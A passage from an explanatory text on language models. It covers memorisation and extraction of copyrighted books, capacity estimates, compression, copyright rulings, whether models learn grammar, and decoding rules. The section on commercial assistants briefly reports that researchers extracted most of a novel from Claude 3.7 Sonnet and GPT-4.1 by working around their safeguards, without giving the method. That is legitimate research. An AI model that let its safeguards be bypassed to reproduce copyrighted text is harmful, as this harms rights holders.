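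In a test of randomly chosen passages from the whole of Books3, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6 per cent, but it had memorised essentially all of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. About 91 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* lay in passages that the model had at least a 1 per cent chance of reproducing, and 43 per cent in passages that it had at least an even chance of reproducing. For *Sandman Slim* the figures were below 0.4 per cent in every model. Most of the 200 books resembled *Sandman Slim*, so an average over a corpus is a very poor guide to any one book.

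The test behind these percentages supplies real text from the book before every passage, so it doesn't show whether the model could reproduce the book without that help. To find out, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter*. Their program used a deterministic search for the most probable continuation and added chapter headings where the output had stopped. It produced a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Most of the differences were in formatting or between British and American spelling. After the first few pages, the model was continuing its own output, and the original opening words were no longer in its input. A few words cannot contain the information in a whole novel, so the rest must have come from the parameters.

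Models may have learned some stored passages from quotations elsewhere rather than from the books themselves. The seven largest models in the study, from several companies, had all memorised the same two parts of *Beloved*, which contain famous quotations found across the Internet. A model can therefore store lines from a book that its developers never used for training.

### Memory or a good guess?

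A model that produces a training passage has not necessarily stored it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?* that a model may answer a sum correctly without having seen it before. Ordinary prose is also predictable in places. Almost any model will give "America" a high probability after "the United States of", whatever text the phrase comes from.

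*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) separates memorisation from good guessing by running the same test on similar text that the model cannot have been trained on. It tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with a public training corpus, on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in that corpus and 5,000 from entries dated after it. With ten-token continuations, the model completed 7.54 per cent of the training passages exactly, but also 1.84 per cent of the later passages, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could have been good guessing. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 per cent and 0.04 per cent. The 0.04 per cent came from a single passage, which was later found in the training corpus.

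They then compared books from Books3 with newer books by the same authors. For each pair, they found the most probable 50-token passage in the newer book, leaving out quotations from older works. They counted a passage in the older book as memorised only if it was more probable than this passage. By this test, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 per cent of *The Hunger Games* and virtually none of *Killer Instinct*.

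The thresholds were very low, between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. At a probability of 10⁻²¹ and a thousand tries a second, it would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95 per cent chance of getting the passage at least once. With a limit of 100,000 tries per passage, the researchers could expect to get only 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, or 18.7 per cent counting slightly altered passages.

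The 68.5 per cent needs careful reading, because a 50-token passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ has an average of only about 0.38 per token. The model has retained something about such a passage, but far less than a copy that somebody could read out. Some of the difference between old and new books may also come from web discussion of a famous thriller's characters and plot, which could make its sentences easier to predict even if the model had not stored them. The 12.3 per cent is much stronger evidence of stored text in the ordinary sense.

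### Assistants that companies sell

Commercial assistants are harder to test, because outsiders cannot see their parameters and the companies add refusals and filters. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, measured how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* they could get from four systems in August and September 2025, counting only long stretches of near-exact text:

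| System | Share of the book |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

These were the best results from deliberate attempts, which for Claude and GPT-4.1 involved working around the system's safeguards. They do not show how often ordinary users would receive such text. They also cannot be used to rank the models by how much they had stored, because the settings differed between systems and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts yielded 10 per cent or less. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the figures are best taken as evidence that a stored book can remain in a model despite post-training and filters.

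### How much room there is

Morris and colleagues tried to measure how much a model could store in total, rather than test particular passages. A model can predict part of real text from general patterns, so they trained small models on random sequences of 64 tokens, drawing each token with equal probability from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries exactly 11 bits, and no pattern in the data can help a model predict it. If the number of bits needed to encode a training token using the model's predictions falls from 11 to 2, the model must have stored 9 bits about that token.

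As the researchers added sequences, the total stored rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored at most about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 sequences. The limit across the models they tested was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added precision was not used for storage.

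Estimates of this figure differ across model families and tests. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter from the same kind of test on another family of transformers. An earlier estimate, based on invented facts, was about 2, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines it with Morris and colleagues' estimate to give a range of 2 to 4. The models in the random-sequence tests had at most about 20 million parameters, several hundred times fewer than a small commercial model.

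Even a rough figure is useful for comparing a model with its corpus. Meta trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is

8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits,

or 3.6 gigabytes. Divided among the training tokens, this comes to

28.8 billion / 15 trillion ≈ 0.002 bits per token.

Suppose that storing a token took only one bit, because the model could infer the rest from general patterns in the language. Even on this very generous assumption, the model could store only about one token in 500, and doing so would use its whole capacity. It therefore can't be a complete copy of its corpus, even if the capacity estimate is ten times too low.

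A model could still store a few whole books easily. A novel of 100,000 tokens at three bits each needs 300,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters can store 252 billion bits, 840,000 times as many. The storage limit therefore rules out copying the whole corpus, but it doesn't rule out copying a particular book.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text, after carefully removing duplicates. They counted information a model held about its training passages as memorisation only if a reference model, trained on much more text, could not predict it. With small training sets, the models mostly memorised. Once the data exceeded a model's capacity, memorisation declined and the model began to predict unseen text better. The researchers suggest that a model with no room left for separate passages has to store what the passages have in common.

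With the largest training sets, the models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones, so Morris and colleagues concluded that all the remaining successes were due to generalisation. Cooper and colleagues object that the supposedly unseen passages may have included near-copies of training passages, and that one test cannot show that extraction is bad evidence in general. Morris and colleagues' conclusion also concerns text from which duplicates had been removed. Real corpora may contain the same famous passage many times, and the evidence on repetition suggests that models are most likely to store such passages.

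### Compression and the blurry JPEG

Arithmetic coding can use any language model to compress text. The sender and the receiver both have the model. They divide the range from 0 to 1 among the possible next tokens in proportion to the probabilities the model gives them. The sender picks the part belonging to the actual token, divides that part in the same way for the next token, and so on.

The bigram model fitted earlier to "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat saw the bird" can serve as an example. Suppose the sender wants to transmit "the dog chased the bird". The first word is certain to be "the", so the range stays as it is. After "the", the model gives "cat" one half, "dog" one quarter and "bird" one quarter:

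cat: 0 to 0.5; dog: 0.5 to 0.75; bird: 0.75 to 1.

The sender picks 0.5 to 0.75 for "dog". The next two words, "chased" and "the", are certain. The range from 0.5 to 0.75 then divides again:

cat: 0.5 to 0.625; dog: 0.625 to 0.6875; bird: 0.6875 to 0.75.

"Bird" narrows the range to between 0.6875 and 0.75, and the end of the sentence is certain, so it doesn't narrow the range further. The width of this range, 1/16, is the probability of the sentence. Every binary number that begins 0.1011 falls inside the range, so the sender transmits 1011. The receiver repeats the divisions to recover the sentence.

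The message is four bits long, the same as the sentence's surprise under the model. In general, a text with probability P takes about −log₂ P bits, so a model with a lower cross-entropy produces shorter files. Conversely, any compression scheme that encodes a text in L bits implicitly gives it a probability of 2⁻ᴸ, so prediction and compression are equivalent in this sense.

The writer Ted Chiang offered a popular version of the compression view in a February 2023 *New Yorker* essay that called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web. The JPEG format makes photographs smaller by discarding fine detail, so the resulting image is an approximation. Chiang's comparison suggests that a chatbot's answers are likewise approximate reconstructions of web pages.

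The equivalence does not quite support this, because the receiver needs the message as well as the model. Suppose a passage of 50 tokens has three bits of surprise per token. The receiver needs a 150-bit message to recover it, because the model alone cannot single it out from a vast number of other passages. If each token has a probability of 0.99, however, the passage has only about 0.7 bits of surprise, and the receiver needs hardly any message. For that passage, the model works like a compressed file. Cooper and Grimmelmann, whom Lemley and Cooper quote, amend Chiang's comparison in a similar way, saying that some parts of the JPEG are blurry while the memorised parts are sharp or nearly so.

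In *Modelling Language* (2024), the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod rejects the comparison between training and image compression because the two have different aims. A JPEG should match its original as closely as the file size allows. Developers want a language model to do well on text outside its training corpus, and they try to stop it from fitting the corpus too closely. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-3 with weight decay, which discourages very large parameters. Developers also test models on tasks that they try to keep out of the training data. In Grindrod's view, a model that exactly reproduced its corpus would be a perfect case of overfitting, which means fitting the training data at the expense of performance on other text. He uses the same argument against the proposal that language models are only "corpus models".

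Grindrod is right about what developers want, but training still lowers the model's surprisal on the corpus itself, and *Harry Potter* ended up in Llama's parameters despite its developers' intentions. A better reason to doubt the JPEG comparison is that a language model trained on one collection of articles can compress articles outside that collection, whereas the JPEG of one photograph doesn't help compress another. The *Wall Street Journal* trigram model did this, with a perplexity of 109 on new text. To compress new text, a model has to contain something that the old and new texts share, in addition to any passages it has stored.

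### What courts have decided

Whether a model contains copies of its training text is also a legal question. If it does, making or downloading the model may infringe copyright, even if nobody ever gets it to produce the text. Defences such as fair use, an American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, might still apply.

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a memorised work is in the model and that the model is therefore a "copy" under American copyright law. They are responding to people who attribute the copying entirely to the user's prompt. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI by saying that a toothpick would infringe too, since someone who measured it precisely enough and translated the result could find any article in it. But the instructions for where to measure the toothpick would have to contain all the information in the article, whereas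 a few words and a short, general-purpose program are enough to get *Harry Potter* out of Llama 3.1 70B. Cooper and Grimmelmann seem to have the stronger argument on the facts, although that does not settle how a statute defines a copy.

Two European courts reached opposite conclusions in November 2025. In a case brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, the Munich Regional Court found that OpenAI's model contained copies of song lyrics, which ChatGPT had reproduced in its answers. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images, was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The two cases involved different laws and different kinds of model, so both courts could be right. The Munich ruling was under appeal in January 2026, according to Ahmed and colleagues.

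The Munich court went further in July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. It ordered the company to pay damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, *taz*, 2026). According to *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026), an article from a branch of Britain's journalists' union, the court treated memorisation in the model as a separate act of reproduction. It reasoned that the model copies the songs because they can be extracted from it, and compared this with JPEG and MP3 files, which also lose some detail.

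American courts have rejected the claim that a model is an infringing work just because of its training data, but they have not yet decided whether a model is a copy of the works it has memorised. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find a copy only where the work is straightforward to extract, a practical approach that they consider unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these lawsuits, though he had no clients when the article appeared. Under that rule, Llama 3.1 70B would probably contain a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*. *The Da Vinci Code* would be a harder case, because a court would have to decide how many tries extraction can take and still be straightforward.

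## Whether a system trained on strings learns more than string statistics

A language model may predict new text from shallow patterns, such as which words often follow which, or from patterns that include the grammar of the language. From the late 1950s, many linguists thought a statistical system could learn only the shallow patterns.

### Chomsky's two sentences

In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Noam Chomsky compared two strings of words:

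Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.

Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Neither makes sense, but English speakers recognise that only the first is grammatical. According to Sprouse and colleagues (2018), native speakers also read the reversed string aloud in a flat voice, as if it were a list, and have trouble remembering it even after several presentations.

Chomsky thought it fair to assume that neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English conversation. He reasoned that any statistical model would therefore have to reject both as equally remote from English. Since speakers can tell them apart, he concluded that grammar must be something other than statistical closeness to English.

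*Formal grammar and information theory* (Pereira, 2000) points out that the argument assumes, without saying so, that a statistical model must give zero probability to anything missing from its training text. That is true of models that use raw counts but not of models that smooth them, and Turing and Good's smoothing method had appeared in 1953.

Smoothing alone may not separate the two strings, however, because they contain the same five words. If none of the word pairs occurs in the training text, a model that falls back on the frequencies of single words will multiply the same five numbers in a different order. Pereira used a bigram model with an extra ingredient, a set of hidden classes:

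P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x) × P(y | c)

Here x is a word, y is the next word, and the sum runs over the classes c. The current word affects how likely each class is, which in turn affects how likely each next word is. The classes are "hidden" because nobody labels them. The training procedure starts with arbitrary probabilities, finds which classes best account for each pair of neighbouring words in the corpus, adjusts the probabilities to match, and repeats.

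Suppose the corpus contains "green fields", "green doors", "new doors" and "new ideas", but never "green ideas". Because "fields", "doors" and "ideas" follow similar words, training tends to put them in the same class. If that class follows "green" 80 per cent of the time and "ideas" makes up a thousandth of the class, then "ideas" has a probability of 0.8 × 0.001, or 0.0008, after "green". If the class containing "green" follows "ideas" only 2 per cent of the time, and "green" makes up a thousandth of that class, then "green" has a probability of 0.00002 after "ideas", which is 40 times lower. Neither pair appears in the corpus, but the model gives them very different probabilities.

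Having few classes forces the model to generalise in this way. A full table of word pairs for a 10,000-word vocabulary has 100 million entries. A model with 16 classes needs only about 320,000 numbers, so it cannot keep a separate record of every pair.

Pereira trained a model with 16 classes on newspaper text and found that it made Chomsky's grammatical string about 200,000 times as probable as the reversed one. If the first words are equally common, an advantage of only about 21 to one at each of the four pairs of neighbouring words is enough to produce that ratio. Sprouse and colleagues note that even ordinary trigram probabilities favour the grammatical string by about 38 to one.

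Pereira's result refutes the claim that every statistical model must treat the two strings alike. It does not show that his model had learned English grammar, since a bigram model cannot match a verb to a subject five words earlier.

### Likely sentences and grammatical sentences

Pereira's calculation does not refute Chomsky's broader claim that being likely and being grammatical are different properties. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 assigns a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ to the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" and about 2⁻⁵⁵ to the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired". The first string is about 64 times as likely, simply because its words are more common.

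Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, worked out when a probability can reveal something about grammar. In their account, a writer first chooses a message m, then puts it into words, either correctly or with an error. The probability of a string is the sum over all the ways it could have come about:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

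where g records whether the wording follows the grammar. If errors are rare and each message has one correct wording, this simplifies. A grammatical string has roughly the probability of its message, P(m). A string with one mistake has roughly e × P(m), where e is a small number that depends on how rarely people make such mistakes.

A common message with a mistake in it can therefore be more likely than a rare message without one. People on Earth write about one moon far more often than about several. Suppose the message that the moon emerges has a probability of one in a million, the message that several moons emerge has a probability of one in a billion, and e, the probability of a mistake, is one in a hundred. Then "The moon emerge" has a probability of one in 100 million, ten times that of "The moons emerge". GPT-2 also gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge".

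Comparing "The moon emerges" with "The moon emerge" avoids the problem. Both express the same message, so P(m) cancels and only the effect of the mistake remains:

P(m) / (e × P(m)) = 1/e

Linguists call two such strings a minimal pair.

Hu and colleagues tested this account on about 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese. The probabilities of the correct and incorrect versions in a pair rose and fell together, as they should if both depend on the message. Larger gaps between the model's probabilities for the two versions tended to go with larger gaps in how acceptable people rated them.

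The account also predicts that probability will be a poor guide to which sentences are grammatical when the sentences are unrelated. The researchers pooled the sentences and tried five scoring formulas, some of which corrected for length or word frequency. Even with the best formula, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence outscored a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On minimal pairs, the models gave the grammatical version a higher probability about 80 per cent of the time.

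Evelina Leivada and colleagues consider it unfair to give models this help, because people can say whether a sentence is grammatical without seeing a corrected version beside it. A model that needs the comparison therefore differs from people. Hu and colleagues reply that a test should suit the system being tested, and that nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube. In other words, a string's probability is not a grammaticality judgement. Even a perfect model of English text would fail the test that compares unrelated sentences, so failing it is poor evidence that a model has learned no grammar.

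Passing a minimal-pair test is not conclusive either. Futrell and Mahowald point out that a simple n-gram model does fairly well on parts of BLiMP, a standard collection of 67,000 English sentence pairs. A convincing test needs sentences in which neighbouring words give no clue to the right answer.

### The String Statistics Strawman

Futrell and Mahowald's article appeared in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* with 25 commentaries from other researchers. In their reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), they set out an argument that they believe lies behind many of the objections. They call it the String Statistics Strawman, and it has three premises and a conclusion:

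1. Language is a formal system that generates grammatical sentences from structural representations.
2. Language models, like Markov models, are statistical models trained on the surface statistics of strings.
3. Linguists have known since Chomsky's 1957 book that surface statistics are not enough to characterise language in this sense.
4. Therefore, language models do not model language in this sense.

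Futrell and Mahowald can accept that language has such a structure and that language models learn from strings. They also accept that early Markov models could not tell grammaticality from frequency, but they deny that the conclusion follows from these premises. A system that learns from strings may still represent something other than strings, just as people who learn to speak from sound waves can represent more than sounds.

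Nor does a model have to choose between being probabilistic and being hierarchical, that is, building phrases inside other phrases. A small grammar can do both. Suppose a noun phrase is singular or plural with equal probability. A singular one is "the cabinet" three times out of four, and otherwise "the cabinet near" followed by another noun phrase. A plural one works in the same way with "the keys". Every sentence is a noun phrase followed by "rusts" if that phrase is singular or "rust" if it is plural. The probability of "the keys near the cabinet rust" is then

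1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/64,

where the factors are for choosing a plural phrase, extending it, choosing a singular phrase inside it, and ending there. "The keys near the cabinet rusts" has a probability of zero. However many cabinets and keys come between the first noun and the verb, the verb still agrees with the first noun. The grammar gives every string a probability, so it is a language model, but no n-gram model could reproduce it, because the distance between noun and verb has no limit.

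The example shows only that such language models can exist. Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge that experiments are needed to determine whether training produces anything similar inside a neural network.

The critics' case is broader than the four-line argument. *Large language models are not about natural language* (Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to that argument. It calls large language models "useless for linguistics" and describes them as probabilistic models of flattened strings of words, much like Markov's analysis of Pushkin's vowels and consonants. It holds that human language is a system in the mind that builds hierarchical structures of thought, and that those structures determine meaning. But it also argues that children need far less language than a model does, and that they pass through stages in which their grammar differs systematically from that of the adults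 around them.

These are good reasons to doubt that a language model learns as a child does, though the difference in the amount of text they learn from varies between models. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) reports that some evidence of hierarchical structure comes from models trained on amounts of text that a child might plausibly encounter. Even a system that learned slowly and inefficiently could still have learned the grammar of English.

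*Machine yearning*, a commentary by Murphy, Morosi and colleagues, relies more on test results. It cites a study in which language models accepted "Eight eighteen resigned seventeen this eight twenty-one any ten warning" as a grammatical sentence. It also cites experiments in English and Norwegian on questions such as "Which letter did she post?", where "which letter" is the object of "post" but comes at the start. The models learned different rules for such sentences from the ones people follow.

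A model needs more than knowledge of grammar to answer whether a sentence is grammatical. Hu and colleagues imagine a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It could have learned the same sentence structure as any other model and still be unable to answer. Some of these questions are also hard for people. Murphy and colleagues had earlier told models that "glart" could mean a group of aliens or the action of pleasing, and asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" was grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, were unsure, but when they asked Claude Opus 4.6, it gave the answer Murphy and colleagues had intended.

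The results on English and Norwegian questions are harder to dismiss, because those experiments did not rely on a model's stated judgements about grammar. Futrell and Mahowald concede that the structures inside models can be wrong and do not always generalise as people's do. The disagreement with Murphy and colleagues is therefore partly about how much grammar a model must get right to count as having learned the grammar of a language. The label "strawman" fits their commentary less well than it fits the claim that a probabilistic system is inherently unable to have a grammar.

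### Agreement between distant words

English verbs agree with their subjects, not with the nearest noun. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, even though "cabinet" is closer. A model that relied on the nearest noun would favour "is".

Futrell and Mahowald report that, in sentences of this kind, GPT-2 always gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one when the subject was plural, and did so in 79 per cent of cases when it was singular. People asked to produce the right verb in such sentences were correct 85 per cent of the time.

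The failures are less damaging than they look, because changing the subject from plural to singular made "is" more probable in every case. So the subject affected the prediction even in the sentences where "are" was more probable than "is". Something else, perhaps a plural noun nearby, raised the probability of "are".

This still does not prove that GPT-2 learned a general rule. Its training text contained many sentences with subjects far from their verbs, so it might have learned a collection of special cases. Murphy and colleagues argue more generally that neural networks can approximate almost any function, so a network's success in imitating a pattern reveals little about the system that produced the pattern.

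Kabir Ahuja and colleagues (2025) met both objections by controlling what their models could learn from. As Futrell and Mahowald describe the experiment, they trained models on simple English-like text in which every subject stood right next to its verb. The text could include "I saw the key to the cabinets", but never "The key to the cabinets is on the table". Two rules fitted it equally well:

- The verb agrees with its subject.
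- The verb agrees with the noun just before it.

The researchers then tested sentences in which the rules give different answers. The models favoured "The key to the cabinets is", in line with the first rule, although no subject was separated from its verb in their training data.

Ahuja and colleagues ran a similar test with questions. "The dog can swim" becomes "Can the dog swim?", and a learner could get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different results for "The dog that can swim has barked". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Has the dog that can swim barked?", while moving the first gives the nonsensical "Can the dog that swim has barked?" In 2018, Thomas McCoy and colleagues had found that recurrent networks, an older design, learned to move the first auxiliary. Futrell and Mahowald report that Ahuja and colleagues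 used the same training data with a more realistic training objective and obtained models that moved the main clause's auxiliary.

A network's ability to approximate any function cannot explain these results, because both rules fit the training text and the network could have represented either. Something in the way it learns must have favoured the hierarchical rule. But the earlier recurrent networks favoured the other rule, so the outcome depends on a network's design and training. The texts were also much simpler than real English.

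### Looking inside the network

A neural network turns each word of a sentence into a long list of numbers, which each successive layer changes. Researchers can check whether these lists contain grammatical information by training a probe, a small separate program, to predict a grammatical feature from them.

Linguists often draw a sentence as a tree in which each word is attached to the word it depends on. In "The keys to the cabinet rust", "keys" is one step from "rust" in the tree, while "cabinet" is further away, even though it is next to "rust" in the sentence. In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced a well-known probe that looks for whole trees. They treated each word's list of numbers as a point in space and searched for a simple transformation that would make the distances between points match the distances in the tree. Using the same transformation on new sentences,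 they recovered much of the tree structure from the distances. Futrell and Mahowald count this among a growing number of studies that have found grammatical structure inside language models.

Murphy and colleagues object that these are the wrong trees. A tree of links between individual words leaves out phrases, such as "the keys to the cabinet", which many linguists regard as the basic units of syntax. They also cite a 2025 study by Pablo Diego-Simón and colleagues as evidence that models have a strong bias towards linear order and do not capture deep syntactic structure. Researchers therefore disagree about how far probe results support a particular theory of syntax, but even a tree of links between words contains information that a list of neighbouring words does not.

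A more serious problem is that a probe may find information that the model never uses. A powerful enough probe may even construct the structure on its own. To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the model's output changes.

Raphaël Millière's commentary on the article explains the interchange intervention, in which a researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one feature, such as "The key to the cabinets" and "The keys to the cabinets". The researcher then takes the part of the network's activity thought to represent the subject's number and copies it from the second run into the first. The first input still has a singular subject, but if the copied activity represents number, the model should now favour "are" over "is". It should do so across many sentences, and copying unrelated activity should not have the same effect.

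Researchers have used interventions of this kind to find structure that several constructions share. In 2025, Sasha Boguraev and colleagues found common mechanisms across different English sentences in which a phrase appears far from its usual place, as "which letter" does in "Which letter did she post?" Jannik Brinkmann and colleagues found that models use shared representations of grammatical concepts across very different languages. A table of neighbouring English words could not contain such shared mechanisms or representations.

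A researcher using these methods could claim that almost any network follows almost any grammar, given a complicated enough scheme for matching the network's activity to the steps of the grammar. Millière suggests allowing only simple matching schemes and requiring them to predict the results of new interventions on unfamiliar kinds of sentence. Under those conditions, interventions are stronger evidence than probes, because they show that the structure affects what the model predicts.

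### Impossible languages

Some linguists believe that the human mind can naturally acquire only certain kinds of language. No known language, for example, forms questions by reversing the order of the words. Chomsky and two co-authors argued in the *New York Times* in 2023 that programs such as ChatGPT learn humanly possible and impossible languages equally easily, so we can learn nothing from them about the human capacity for language.

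Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training models on ordinary English and on altered versions of it. In one version, they shuffled the words of each sentence at random. In another, they used a different fixed order for each sentence length. For example, every five-word sentence might follow the order 3-5-1-4-2, so "the dog chased a cat" becomes "chased cat the a dog". The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions.

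Researchers disagree about how to interpret the results. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, say that only the two shuffled languages were clearly harder to learn than English and that models learned several others almost as easily. Futrell and Mahowald, who co-authored the original study, reply that every altered version was harder. Both descriptions can be true if many of the differences were small.

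Bowers and Mitchell also dismiss the shuffled languages as uninformative. They argue that random shuffling leaves no word order to learn, and that shuffling by length creates several scrambled languages instead of one. They are clearly right about random shuffling. Five different words can go in 120 orders, so random shuffling can add up to log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits, of surprise to a five-word sentence, and no learner could avoid it. But shuffling by length adds no unpredictability, because anyone who knows the order used for each length can undo it. A perfect model would have the same cross-entropy on the shuffled text as on English, so the models' greater difficulty must come from the way they learn. Futrell and Mahowald suggest that part of the explanation is a bias towards languages that, like human languages, keep words that help predict one another close together.

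Other experiments have found less difference. Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues found in 2024 that models did equally well on scientific text written forwards and backwards. Bolhuis and colleagues take this as evidence that models cannot tell possible languages from impossible ones. But reversal seems a weak test of whether models learn hierarchy, because reversed English is exactly as predictable overall as English and still has phrases inside phrases, in mirror image.

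A better test would compare a rule based on phrases with one based on counting words. Tim Hunter pointed out in 2024 that Kallini and colleagues had not quite done this, and Murphy and colleagues repeat the objection. One of the altered languages placed a grammatical marker a fixed number of words after the verb, but the comparison language placed it right beside the verb. The counting rule might have been harder to learn just because the marker was further away. A fair comparison would also put the marker at a distance from the verb, but at a point that depends on where a phrase ends.

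People do seem to prefer human-like languages more strongly than models do. *A promise of LLMs*, another commentary, cites a 2025 cross-linguistic study by Xiulin Yang and colleagues on this point, and notes that children who learn an artificial language with unnatural patterns will change it to resemble real languages. But people can learn impossible rules too. Futrell and Mahowald report that volunteers in a 2003 brain-imaging study by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues learned an impossible variety of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. Bolhuis and colleagues cite the same study because a brain network involving Broca's area, which is important for language, responded differently to the impossible rules. The volunteers may have treated these rules more as a puzzle than as a language.

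In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, Kallini and Potts (2025) propose building models that better separate possible and impossible languages, to discover which biases help. This would be useful for studying how people learn. Whether models can also learn impossible languages matters less to the question of whether they learn more than string statistics, because a model that can learn an impossible language can still have learned a possible one.

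### Producing sentences and identifying a language

Two mathematical results bear on whether fluent output proves that a system has learned a language's grammar. In *Language identification in the limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold studied a learner that receives the sentences of an unknown language one at a time. Every sentence eventually appears, but nobody tells the learner which strings are ungrammatical. After each sentence, the learner guesses which language on a given list it is hearing. It succeeds if it eventually guesses the right one and never changes its guess after that.

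The languages in this example all contain laughs of every length ("ha", "haha", "hahaha" and so on) but differ in their sighs. Language 1 contains only the sigh "oh", Language 2 also contains "ohoh", Language 3 adds "ohohoh", and so on. One further language, the unlimited one, contains sighs of every length.

No learner can identify every language on this list. Suppose one could. A hostile teacher presents laughs and "oh" until the learner guesses Language 1, as it eventually must. The teacher then adds "ohoh" and continues until the learner guesses Language 2, and so on without end. Over time, the teacher presents every laugh and every sigh, which together make up the unlimited language. But the learner never stops changing its guess, so it fails to identify that language.

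In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan set the learner an easier task. It must reach a point after which every sentence it produces is new and valid, but it doesn't have to name the language. With laughs and sighs, the learner can easily do this by always producing a laugh longer than any it has heard, because laughs of every length belong to every language on the list.

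Most lists have no such safe option, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that the task is possible for any list of languages that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, provided each language has infinitely many sentences. The learner works through a longer and longer part of the list, discarding any language that lacks a sentence it has heard. It then finds the remaining languages that lie entirely inside every remaining language earlier on the list, and takes its next sentence from the last of these.

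This works because the examples eventually rule out every earlier language that does not contain all of the true one. From then on, the true language passes the learner's test. Any later language that also passes must lie inside the true language, so all its sentences are valid. The learner may never identify the true language.

Hu and colleagues see a connection between the theorems and their own finding that models which almost always write grammatical sentences still give many ungrammatical strings higher probabilities than grammatical ones. The theorems show that producing valid new sentences does not prove that a system has identified a language, but they do not show that real models have failed to learn a grammar.

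Gold's result depends on a teacher who can hold back sentences for as long as necessary. Ordinary text has no such teacher, so the absence of a sentence is evidence about what the language allows. If speakers of the unlimited language used ten-syllable sighs in one sentence out of a hundred, the chance of hearing none in a thousand independent sentences would be 0.99 to the thousandth power, or about 1 in 23,000. A learner that had heard none could reasonably conclude that the language did not allow them.

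Kleinberg and Mullainathan's task also does not require a learner to give reasonable probabilities to the whole range of things people write, which a language model must do to achieve a low cross-entropy on new text. A learner that produces only laughs will generate valid sentences forever, but it would fail as a language model because it gives every sigh a probability of zero and its surprisal at the first one would be infinite. The theorem does not show that a system could assign reasonable probabilities to English text without learning English grammar.

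## How text is drawn from the model and how later training changes it

To produce text from a language model, a program runs the model on the text so far, uses the model's probabilities to pick the next token, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The rule for picking tokens is called the decoding rule, and one model can produce very different text under different rules. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant regards the rule as an interface between the model and its users rather than a part of the model, but grants that nobody can really use the model without one.

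### Always taking the likeliest token

In the bigram model fitted to "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat saw the bird", the word after "the" is "cat" with probability 0.5, "dog" with 0.25 and "bird" with 0.25. Greedy decoding picks "cat" every time. After "cat", the word "saw" and the end of the sentence are equally probable. If the program breaks the tie by ending the sentence, it writes "the cat". If it always chooses "saw", it repeats "the cat saw the cat saw the cat" forever. The words "dog" and "bird" never appear, although together they have half the probability after "the".

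Large models also get into loops under greedy decoding. According to Aboulalaâ, this happens because each likely token creates a context in which the same choice is likely again.

Greedy decoding can also miss the most probable sentence. Suppose a reply begins with "yes" 60 per cent of the time and "no" 40 per cent. Ten equally likely endings can follow "yes", while a reply that begins with "no" stops there nine times out of ten. Greedy decoding starts with "yes" and produces a reply with a probability of 0.06, although "no" alone has a probability of 0.36. Beam search avoids this mistake by keeping several of the most probable partial texts at each step. It works well in translation, where the original sentence largely determines the output, but in stories and conversation it tends to produce short, bland or repetitive text.

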